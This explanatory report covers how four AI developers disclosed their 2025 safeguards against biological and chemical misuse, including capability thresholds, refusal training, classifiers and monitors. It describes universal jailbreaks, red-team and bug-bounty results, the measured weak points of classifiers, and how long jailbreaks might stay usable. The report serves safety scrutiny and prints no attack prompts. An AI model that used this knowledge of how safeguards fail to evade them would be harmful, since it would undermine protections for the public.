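# How Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI disclosed their biological and chemical misuse safeguards in 2025

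## Why developers began publishing misuse safeguards in 2025

Large language models can answer questions about biology and chemistry, and some of the answers would help a person trying to make a weapon. In 2025 four companies began to publish accounts of their misuse safeguards, which are measures intended to stop users from getting dangerous help from a model or to catch them when they try. The companies were Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Google DeepMind, the Google division that makes Gemini; and xAI, which makes Grok. Most of the accounts appeared in system cards, which some developers call model cards. These documents describe a model's abilities, tests and safety measures.

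Developers had been training models to refuse dangerous requests for years before 2025. Until that spring, a developer could also argue that its models weren't able to help a would-be attacker much. Between May and August, all four companies stopped relying on that argument for biology, and so came to depend more on refusals and the other defences around them.

### Two arguments for releasing a model

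A developer can argue that a model is safe from misuse because it lacks the dangerous ability, or accept that the model has or might have the ability and argue that safeguards contain it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allows both arguments. The company may release a model whose abilities are far enough below certain listed levels. It may also release a model that has passed one of those levels if it has put stronger protections in place and checked that the model doesn't need even stronger ones.

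A policy of this kind, linking dangerous abilities to required protections, is a safety framework, and the listed levels are capability thresholds.

To show that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, testers measure what it can do without safeguards. They often use a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals, because a model that declines the test questions reveals little about what it can do. If even that version does badly, it matters less whether somebody gets past the public version's safeguards. The argument is harder to make when the results are no longer clearly bad. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the closer a model comes to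 a threshold, the longer it takes to work out which side it is on.

The second argument needs evidence that the safeguards hold when people try hard to defeat them. A developer can't publish all of that evidence without helping those people.

Anthropic was the first of the four developers to switch from arguing that a model's capabilities were too limited to be dangerous to arguing that its safeguards were adequate. It had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its previous leading model, to be far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In May 2025, it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed that threshold, so it released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same family, did not come near the threshold in Anthropic's tests, so that same month the company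 still relied on the earlier argument for Sonnet 4.

In its framework, dated 15 April, OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had made them safe to deploy "until now". It said that even its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe risks in biology with the safeguards off, but it expected this to change soon. On 18 June, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) forecast that OpenAI's coming models would reach High, the company's threshold for biological and chemical danger, and placed its reasoning model o3 below that threshold. A month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user, and treated it as High in the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. OpenAI did the same in August for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5.

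On 1 August, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had enough knowledge in some CBRN scenarios to trigger an early warning. Google had not yet determined whether the model had reached the threshold itself. In the meantime, the company relied on added safeguards and an internal safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

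The change is harder to date at xAI because it has no capability threshold for a model to cross. The *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025), last updated on 20 August, accepts that advanced models without safeguards could make CBRN weapons easier to develop, and describes filters that block certain biological and chemical topics. For other risks, xAI kept to the older argument, judging that its models did not substantially raise the risk of nuclear or radiological misuse and remained less capable than a human professional at offensive hacking.

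These concessions were narrow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each said they did not know whether their model had crossed the threshold, and each called its decision precautionary. Anthropic left open a return to weaker protections if further tests came out well. An attacker also needs more than knowledge. Google cited restricted materials and specialised skills, and OpenAI cited access to laboratories, though it added that such barriers are "not absolute". It is quite possible that some of these models would have given a novice little real help. But when a developer declines to claim that, its public case for releasing the model depends on the safeguards, which is why AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* said that OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time.

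### How the safeguards fit together

The first defence is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Dual-use requests are difficult because the same laboratory technique can serve both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. OpenAI says it gives the general public high-level explanations but withholds step-by-step instructions and help with troubleshooting experiments.

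Jailbreaks are prompts that get past a model's refusals by leading it to disregard its training. Many work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that gets past a system's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous subject. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company worries most about universal jailbreaks because it expects that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works only once would then be of limited use. Anthropic acknowledged that this assumption could be wrong, since somebody might get a workable plan in a short session and carry it out without the model.

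Refusal training alone tends to fail against a determined user, so the four developers describe further safeguards. The most prominent are classifiers, separate models that read prompts or answers and block or flag those on a forbidden subject. An attacker then has to get the main model to answer without triggering the classifier. Classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate biologists, so developers aim them at a narrow range of topics. Developers also run slower checks on stored conversations, which can't stop an answer but can lead to a suspended account or, at OpenAI in egregious cases, a report to the police.

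Developers test their safeguards by red-teaming, which means asking people or programs to try to make the system fail. This is difficult in biology because, as OpenAI observed, most expert red-teamers can't judge whether an answer about pathogens is dangerous, and most biologists have little practice at attacking models. OpenAI therefore put the two groups in mixed teams for its most sophisticated tests.

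All of these defences depend on the user reaching the model through the developer's own service. Someone who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, could run it elsewhere without the developer's classifiers. Google DeepMind (2025), in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, noted that access to the weights may also let people remove safeguards trained into the model. The frameworks therefore pair misuse safeguards with security requirements to protect the weights from theft.

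### Where each company draws the line

The thresholds mostly concern uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with the other tools available to them. Google calls a threshold a critical capability level (CCL).

| Developer and term | Wording | Uplift compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CBRN-3 | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | Tools available in 2023 |
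| OpenAI: High capability | The model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind: CBRN Uplift Level 1 | The model can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", giving that actor a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | Not using generative AI |
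| xAI: no capability threshold | The released system must keep to "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" | None |

The first three thresholds look similar and probably describe roughly the same level of danger, but a model could cross one and not another. Google defines its threshold by an actor's resources, while Anthropic and OpenAI define theirs by the actor's training. OpenAI's covers only biological and chemical threats, and the company uses biological tests as the indicator for both because it considers biological threats more serious. Anthropic gave two versions of CBRN-3 in May 2025. Under its policy, a model has to help people create or obtain a weapon "and" deploy it. In its ASL-3 reports, the company wrote "obtaining, producing, or deploying", which a model could satisfy by helping with a single stage.

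The last column compares models against a fixed starting point. If developers instead measured each model against whatever was on the market that month, including rival models, every release would look like a small step. If another company released a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements, provided that OpenAI said so publicly, overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI stayed more protective than the rival.

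Google's framework also has an earlier alert threshold. A model that crosses it may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests, so Google assesses the model more closely and plans a response. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed this threshold.

xAI measures how often its model, with safeguards in place, answers questions it shouldn't, using a set of harmless and restricted questions that it developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The other three companies assess whether a model would be dangerous without safeguards, and strengthen its protections if so. xAI sets a numerical limit on the rate of improper answers, while the other three definitions contain no number. But the limit is the same for a model that knows little virology and for one that knows more than most virologists. xAI does test for such knowledge, with public benchmarks of practical virology and laboratory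 protocols, but in the August document no score on those tests triggers anything. It said it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. An average rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A system that answers one restricted question in twenty at random is much less useful to an attacker than one that always answers when given a particular prompt.

These definitions applied to the mid-2025 releases. Google moved to version 3 of its framework in September 2025, and on 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version, set out in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

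### What the companies had promised to publish

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments by 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks before the next summit, due in France. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose those thresholds, and describe how safeguards would keep risks within them. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks within the thresholds.

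They also promised "public transparency" on how they carried this out, and public reporting of what their models can and can't do. A company could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but it should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as its home government. The signatories also agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models and safeguards.

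The text sets a deadline only for the frameworks. The companies did not agree to publish a system card by the day a model goes on sale, and they did not specify what evidence about safeguards "public transparency" would include. Each company decided these matters for itself. Anthropic's policy promised to release key materials on the testing and deployment of its models, with sensitive information removed. OpenAI promised to publish information about the safeguards for any model beyond High, redacted or summarised where necessary. The disclosure section in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covered telling governments about serious unmitigated risks and possibly informing other organisations. xAI listed kinds of information that it "may" publish.

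### Releases and documents in 2025

- 2 February: OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that compiles reports from the web. The system card followed weeks later, as Fortune (2025) noted.
- 25 March: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, and in it the company promised further reports on dangerous capabilities. A technical report on the Gemini 2.5 series came in June.
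- 22 May: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 together with a system card, its report on activating ASL-3 and a redacted version of its safeguards report.
- 9 July: xAI released Grok 4. Its model card and the updated *Risk Management Framework* are dated 20 August, six weeks later.
- 17 July: OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with a system card. It was the first OpenAI product with the High classification for biological risk, Fortune (2025) reported.
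- 1 August: Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with a model card.
- 7 August: OpenAI released GPT-5 with a system card.
- 19 September: xAI released Grok 4 Fast with xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025).
- 18 November: Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and published Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month.

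## Anthropic's ASL-3 reports for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published four documents alongside Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers the model's capabilities, including how much it might help someone plan a biological attack. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains why the company applied ASL-3 and describes both the misuse safeguards and the security protecting the model's weights. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (the safeguards report) gives the detailed argument that the misuse safeguards are good enough. A brief announcement summarised the decision and listed what Anthropic was not trying to prevent, such as jailbreaks that work on only a few questions and requests for single facts that anyone can look up.

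Most of the evidence about safeguards is in the safeguards report, a redacted version of an internal document that Anthropic's policy requires. Under that policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the case for the safeguards is good enough. Before going ahead, they share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on policy changes. Outside experts may comment, but Anthropic doesn't need their agreement.

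### Why Anthropic could not rule out the threshold

In one trial, groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only the internet, while other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic expressed these results as uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

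Anthropic's threat analysis had set acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 times or less, and significant additional risk at 5 times or more. Opus 4's uplift was slightly below 2.8 times, but the averages had margins of 11 to 13 percentage points, so a repeat of the trial could easily have put it above that threshold. However, all participants, including those with access to Opus 4, made plans with critical failures.

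Other tests were just as mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models over three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also reported errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic also set the models two long virology tasks, treating a score under 50% as ruling out the dangerous ability and one over 80% as ruling it in. Given five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, so "could not rule out" if anything understates the results.

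Almost all the evidence concerned biological risks. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on a US government agency and does not publish the agency's results.

### From sustained help to universal jailbreaks

The ASL-3 standard requires measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic said it could not quantify this because nobody has real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks. It took the standard to mean that it had to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use such a weapon, and put significant obstacles in the way.

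Anthropic's case for the safeguards is that it expects a non-expert attacker to need sustained help from the model, and therefore a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak would also have to preserve most of the model's ability, since a non-expert can't tell good laboratory advice from bad. Anthropic calls such jailbreaks "highly effective". At the time, anyone could easily find them for most AI models. If Anthropic can make them rare and fix each one soon after it appears, the attacker loses the sustained help they need.

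Much depends on the assumption about sustained help, which Anthropic developed with Deloitte, SecureBio and a workshop of other experts. Outsiders can't check the assumption because Anthropic kept the specific threat models private. Anthropic conceded that its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little help or who pursues a kind of weapon it didn't focus on.

"Significant obstacles" is also an easier standard to meet than some of the policy's own wording. One ASL-3 criterion is that red-teaming should show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledged that stricter readings of the standard were possible but rejected them, partly because the policy provides for monitoring and quick repairs, which would make little sense if safeguards were expected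 never to fail. That is a good argument against requiring perfection, but a standard could be much stricter than "significant obstacles" without requiring it.

### The layers of defence

The main new safeguard is a pair of Constitutional Classifiers, one checking what users write and the other what Claude writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and block. For chemistry, it might permit explanations of school-level reactions and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model then writes many example questions and answers in each category. Other programs translate and rephrase the examples and add known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the result. To cover a new danger, staff can edit the list and generate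 new examples.

As Claude writes an answer, the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. It updates this estimate after each token (a word or piece of a word), and if the estimate passes a set level, the system stops the answer. Users can still see ordinary answers as Claude writes them.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each safeguard contributed by replaying a sample of red-teamers' prompts. A helpful-only model gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the safeguards. Ordinary refusal training reduced the share only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

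Claude Opus 4's strongest safeguard, its classifiers, at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also concerns chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. For those three, Opus 4 relied on refusal training and Anthropic's older detection systems. Anthropic disclosed this limit in a footnote and said it was considering other CBRN threats.

The remaining layers mostly help Anthropic to find and repair failures:

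- Offline monitoring uses more powerful classifiers on stored conversations. These can be slower and more thorough than the real-time ones, but privacy rules and data-retention limits restrict what they can examine.
- A bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, with more for those that work on more questions and draw out better answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find the best kind would earn $520 an hour.
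- Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and for stolen access keys belonging to customers with exemptions.
- When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days. A deeper flaw might take weeks or months.
- Organisations with a legitimate need, such as some biology researchers, can apply for exemptions from the real-time classifiers. Staff vet them by hand, continue to monitor their use and can turn the classifiers back on.

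### What red-teamers managed against earlier versions

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and estimate that 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten CBRN questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Under a stricter measure that required roughly full detail, no participant got more than six answers, even with all their attempts combined.

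Anthropic could not have sold that prototype, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version with smaller classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. This version blocked over 95% of chemical-weapons jailbreaks in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, but the human red-teamers had not tested it.

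The same study includes a simple calculation of what partial success would mean for an attacker. It treats making a weapon as a series of steps and gives the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one, so the chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps would be about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, but an attacker with a universal jailbreak will tend to succeed at every step, which is why such jailbreaks are dangerous. Sharma and colleagues offered the calculation as an illustration rather than an estimate.

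Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. In the safeguards report, Anthropic said that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and only four of them answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. People who had answered seven questions still needed at least three more hours for the last. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

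Anthropic added that successful jailbreaks produced worse answers. It scored each answer by how many of the details typical of an unguarded, "helpful-only" model it contained. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers that passed had 59% to 75% of the unguarded model's score. On the eighth, they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model, 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic described the unguarded scores as "consistently much higher". Anthropic noted that participants moved on as soon as they reached a passing score, so these figures don't show the best answers they could have obtained.

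### Tests of the classifiers for Claude Opus 4

The public challenge tested a different system from the one deployed with Opus 4. Its questions were about chemistry, while the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biology. The challenge also used larger classifiers than the deployed ones, and Anthropic allowed them to block more harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic listed these differences and warned that the deployed system might be less robust as a result. To relate the challenge results to the deployed system, it ran automated tests on the classifiers it was preparing to release.

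| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public benchmark that stands in for dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark of practical virology | 72.3% |
| Material from an internal trial about planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions combined with known jailbreaks, 10,000 examples in all | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% (earlier system: 93.1%) |

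The two lowest figures are less alarming than they look because WMDP and VCT leave out the most hazardous material, so a well-targeted classifier should let some of their questions through. Neither figure therefore measures recall, the share of truly dangerous requests that the classifiers catch. The 100% from the internal trial comes closer to measuring recall, though Anthropic did not publish how many items the trial included.

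The 99.7% figure is based on 10,000 examples, but they all come from 25 questions and use techniques that Anthropic already knew about. The comparison in the last row is more useful because both systems faced the same attacks. The newer classifiers did better, but people had designed those attacks to beat an earlier system, and someone who could experiment on the new one would look for its own weak points. According to the system card, when requests didn't use a jailbreak, the ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful biology answer the model had given in an earlier round of tests.

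Anthropic also tested how well it could repair the classifiers after an attack. It divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date, used a language model to write variations on the older attacks, and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. Wrongful blocking on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Since all the attacks came from one red-teaming programme, the later ones probably resembled the earlier ones. Anthropic said elsewhere that the method works less well on attacks unlike those in the training data.

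An appendix to the safeguards report describes a small experiment on whether a working jailbreak would help a novice. Anthropic recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology and split them into three equal groups. Each person had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group used only internet searches, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The third group got an extra day because of technical problems. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two, and there was no statistically significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group.

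This experiment provides the most direct evidence in the reports, because it measures what an attacker could do and not just whether a classifier blocked something, but the evidence is limited. With groups of eight people, the experiment could easily miss a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would damage the model's answers as much.

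Later results support that warning. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions unrelated to weapons. It answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, and 32.3% and 49% under two different jailbreaks. The Anthropic researchers expected that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduced accuracy less.

Anthropic also published later bug-bounty results for a system that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same design, an input and an output classifier trained on CBRN content. Four jailbreaks got answers to every target question with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. The questions and participants differed from those of the public challenge, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Still, both results suggest that a skilled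 person could find a universal jailbreak in about a working week.

### One day in five to ten

Determined experts can find jailbreaks, so the case for the safeguards depends on how long each jailbreak stays useful. Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less".

Anthropic gave reasons for this estimate but published no calculation. The figure must depend on how often such jailbreaks become public and how long each one lasts. If a new one appeared every 40 days and Anthropic fixed it in five, for example, one would be available an eighth of the time, which is within the estimate. Taking ten days to fix it would raise that to a quarter, which is outside the estimate. Anthropic's range for a quick repair was one to ten days, so the estimate holds only if new public jailbreaks are rare and fixes are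 fairly prompt. When it made the estimate, the company had no track record of running these classifiers on a public model under ASL-3.

Even if the estimate is right, the risk does not necessarily fall by 80% or 90%. Anthropic's policy defines the CBRN-3 threshold in terms of an attacker with up to a year to spend. One day in every five to ten is 36 to 73 days a year, and a person can ask dozens of questions in a day. A patient attacker could save up questions and wait. They would have to notice each new jailbreak before Anthropic fixed it, avoid the offline monitoring every time and make do with worse answers. These are real obstacles, but intermittent access is still worth more to a patient attacker than 10% or 20% of full access.

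The estimate also covers only public jailbreaks, which Anthropic considered the most important of seven routes to a weapon. The other six were finding a jailbreak oneself, buying one privately, getting hold of a trusted customer's exemption, stealing the model's weights, using a copy that another thief had released, and learning enough from questions that look harmless. Anthropic judged each of these unlikely. For private jailbreaks, it argued that an attacker would have to find one well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists, and then keep it secret. This is plausible as long as the bounty pays more than a private buyer would, and Anthropic said it would watch the black market for signs that it didn't.

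Anthropic promised to reconsider the whole case at least once a year. If it learned of a change that materially weakened the case, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and act within 30 days.

### Protecting the weights, and the change for insiders

These safeguards would not stop someone who had the model's weights from misusing it. Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, most of them standard practice at security-conscious companies. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, explain why they need it and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Company computers run only approved software. The company counted 5.2% of its staff as working on security or closely related jobs; in its policy, it had expected 5% to 10%.

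The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, the limit would make them slow to copy and give security staff more time to notice a theft. The control was still preliminary in May 2025, but Anthropic expected the limits to become tight enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into other systems.

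The ASL-3 security standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states, but not states that specifically target Anthropic. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, the company narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new text excludes all "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

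The definition of "sophisticated" depends on access, not skill, so a junior engineer who is allowed to request access counts. Anthropic did not say how many employees that includes. If the number is large, the standard has become much weaker. A large number would also increase the risk from outside attacks, because criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account. The two-person rule reduces that risk, since one stolen account should not be enough to reach the weights.

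Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It argued that theft of the weights contributes little to the risk from amateur weapon-makers, and promised stronger protection against insiders at higher security levels. Although an amateur is unlikely to steal a model, a more capable thief might take it for commercial reasons and let it spread, which is close to one of the seven routes in the safeguards report. The timing also makes it unclear whether Anthropic's security would have met the standard as previously worded.

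### The dispute over defining ASL-4

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". On the day Opus 4 was released, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had abandoned this promise. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Since a revision in October 2024, the policy had used AI Safety Levels as names for sets of safeguards, and it no longer required the company to define the next set in advance.

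Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts in a personal capacity, replied "This is false" to the same accusation on a forum and said the company had tested Opus 4 against the higher thresholds before release.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold called CBRN-4, which a model reaches if it could bring a team with the skills of new biology PhDs close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme. The system card describes tests for this threshold, including computational biology tasks and questioning by experts. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was far below the threshold, but called its work on such threats preliminary.

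Lovely replied that the 2023 promise was more specific. Anthropic had committed to define "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and the current policy did not include them. He also pointed out that the main version history didn't mention dropping the promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

Anthropic had defined a threshold and tested against it, as it said, but Lovely was right that it had dropped a more demanding promise and done little to draw attention to the change. Dropping the promise probably had little practical effect for Opus 4, because the model tested far below CBRN-4. In a comment under a republished copy of his article, Lovely described the change to the insider rules as the more significant retreat.

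### What Anthropic published afterwards

The January 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues is the most detailed later account of the same safeguards. After finding weaknesses in the earlier design, they replaced its input classifier with one that reads Claude's answer alongside the user's request. To reduce computation, the final version uses a very lightweight detector that reads signals from inside Claude as it writes and passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the detector passed on about 5.5% of conversations.

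Paid red-teamers attacked four versions. In the paper, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Found by bounty participants: jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Computing cost relative to earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100% |
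| Classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8% |
| Final version, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5% |

The cost clearly fell by a large amount. The final version also refused only 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the practical version from early 2025 and 0.073% for the generation just before it.

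The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the earlier design. With only one vulnerability found, the true rate could, by the usual statistical standard, be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the rate measured for the earlier design. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using substantial effort and automated tools, although bounty participants had found none. Government testers also attacked versions of the system, and the paper thanks them but does not give their results separately.

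In February 2026, Anthropic counted these classifiers among the policy's successes, writing that the need to meet the ASL-3 standard had pushed the company to build more accurate ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect the same month, moves the AI Safety Levels to an appendix and relies on Risk Reports. These reports cover all of the company's deployed models together and have their own rules for redaction and outside review. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps that structure.

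By June 2026, Anthropic had also changed what happens when a safeguard is triggered. When biology safeguards flag a request to Claude Fable 5, a newer and more capable model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user can see the switch, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

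## OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI was already using a monitor for dangerous biology questions in April 2025, three months before it treated any model as High. It described the monitor that month in the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which covers two reasoning models. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews tests of dangerous abilities, had placed both models below the High threshold, so OpenAI's framework didn't call for a safeguards report. OpenAI strengthened its defences anyway because several of its tests indicated that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and it expected them to reach that point soon.

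OpenAI used some familiar defences, such as removing weapons-related material from the training data and training the models to refuse high-risk requests. It also used a new defence, a reasoning monitor, which is a separate model that works through a conversation step by step and can block the answer. To test it, OpenAI simulated how the monitor would have handled 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe over about a thousand hours of work. The monitor missed four, a recall of 98.7%. The simulation did not cover what attackers would do after being blocked. OpenAI noted that they could try another approach and said it relied on human monitoring to deal with those who did.

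### Why ChatGPT agent was the first High model

ChatGPT agent combined two earlier OpenAI products, deep research and Operator, which controls a web browser. When OpenAI launched it on 17 July 2025, the company had no definitive evidence that the agent had crossed the High threshold. OpenAI treated it as High because earlier models were already near the threshold and each new one had improved a little. The company judged that enough small improvements could together take a model past the threshold, even if none of them looked important alone.

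The test scores were unremarkable. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, a helpful-only version did no better than earlier models, although every model tested beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, this version scored higher than any previous OpenAI model but lower than the median of 19 PhD scientists.

The agent improved more clearly at finding and combining scattered sources. SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, particularly graduate students. They also found mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's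 work and thousands of dollars. OpenAI therefore based its decision more on the trend than on any single result.

### Two kinds of attacker and three kinds of content

OpenAI developed its threat model with outside specialists, including SecureBio. It covers two pathways to harm. In the first, which the High threshold describes, the model helps novices acquire or create a known biological threat and deploy it. In the second, the model helps experts create, modify and deploy known threats. OpenAI added the expert pathway because the specialists raised it, and said safeguards against that pathway were in place before launch.

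The company then mapped the stages an attacker would go through with a respiratory virus and picked out the "critical" steps. A step counts as critical if an attacker can't succeed without it, several types of attacker would need it, and AI would be central to completing it. OpenAI published this definition but not the steps. It concluded that an attacker would have to keep consulting the model for weeks or months. This assumption, which Anthropic shares, led OpenAI to the same priority of preventing universal jailbreaks.

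Both pathways are biological. The High category also covers chemical weapons, and OpenAI presented the safeguards as protection against both biological and chemical weapons. But the content categories and the first filter concern biology, and OpenAI described no chemical counterpart to either. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 had a similar gap, which Anthropic stated in a footnote, but OpenAI did not state its gap explicitly in the card.

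OpenAI sorts biological content into three main categories, which it uses both to train the model and to build the monitors around it.

| Category | What it covers | What OpenAI trained the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that belongs to weapons work and is unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as evading the checks on DNA orders | Refuse |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that would make a real difference to designing, altering, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine or a therapy | Give no detailed, actionable help |
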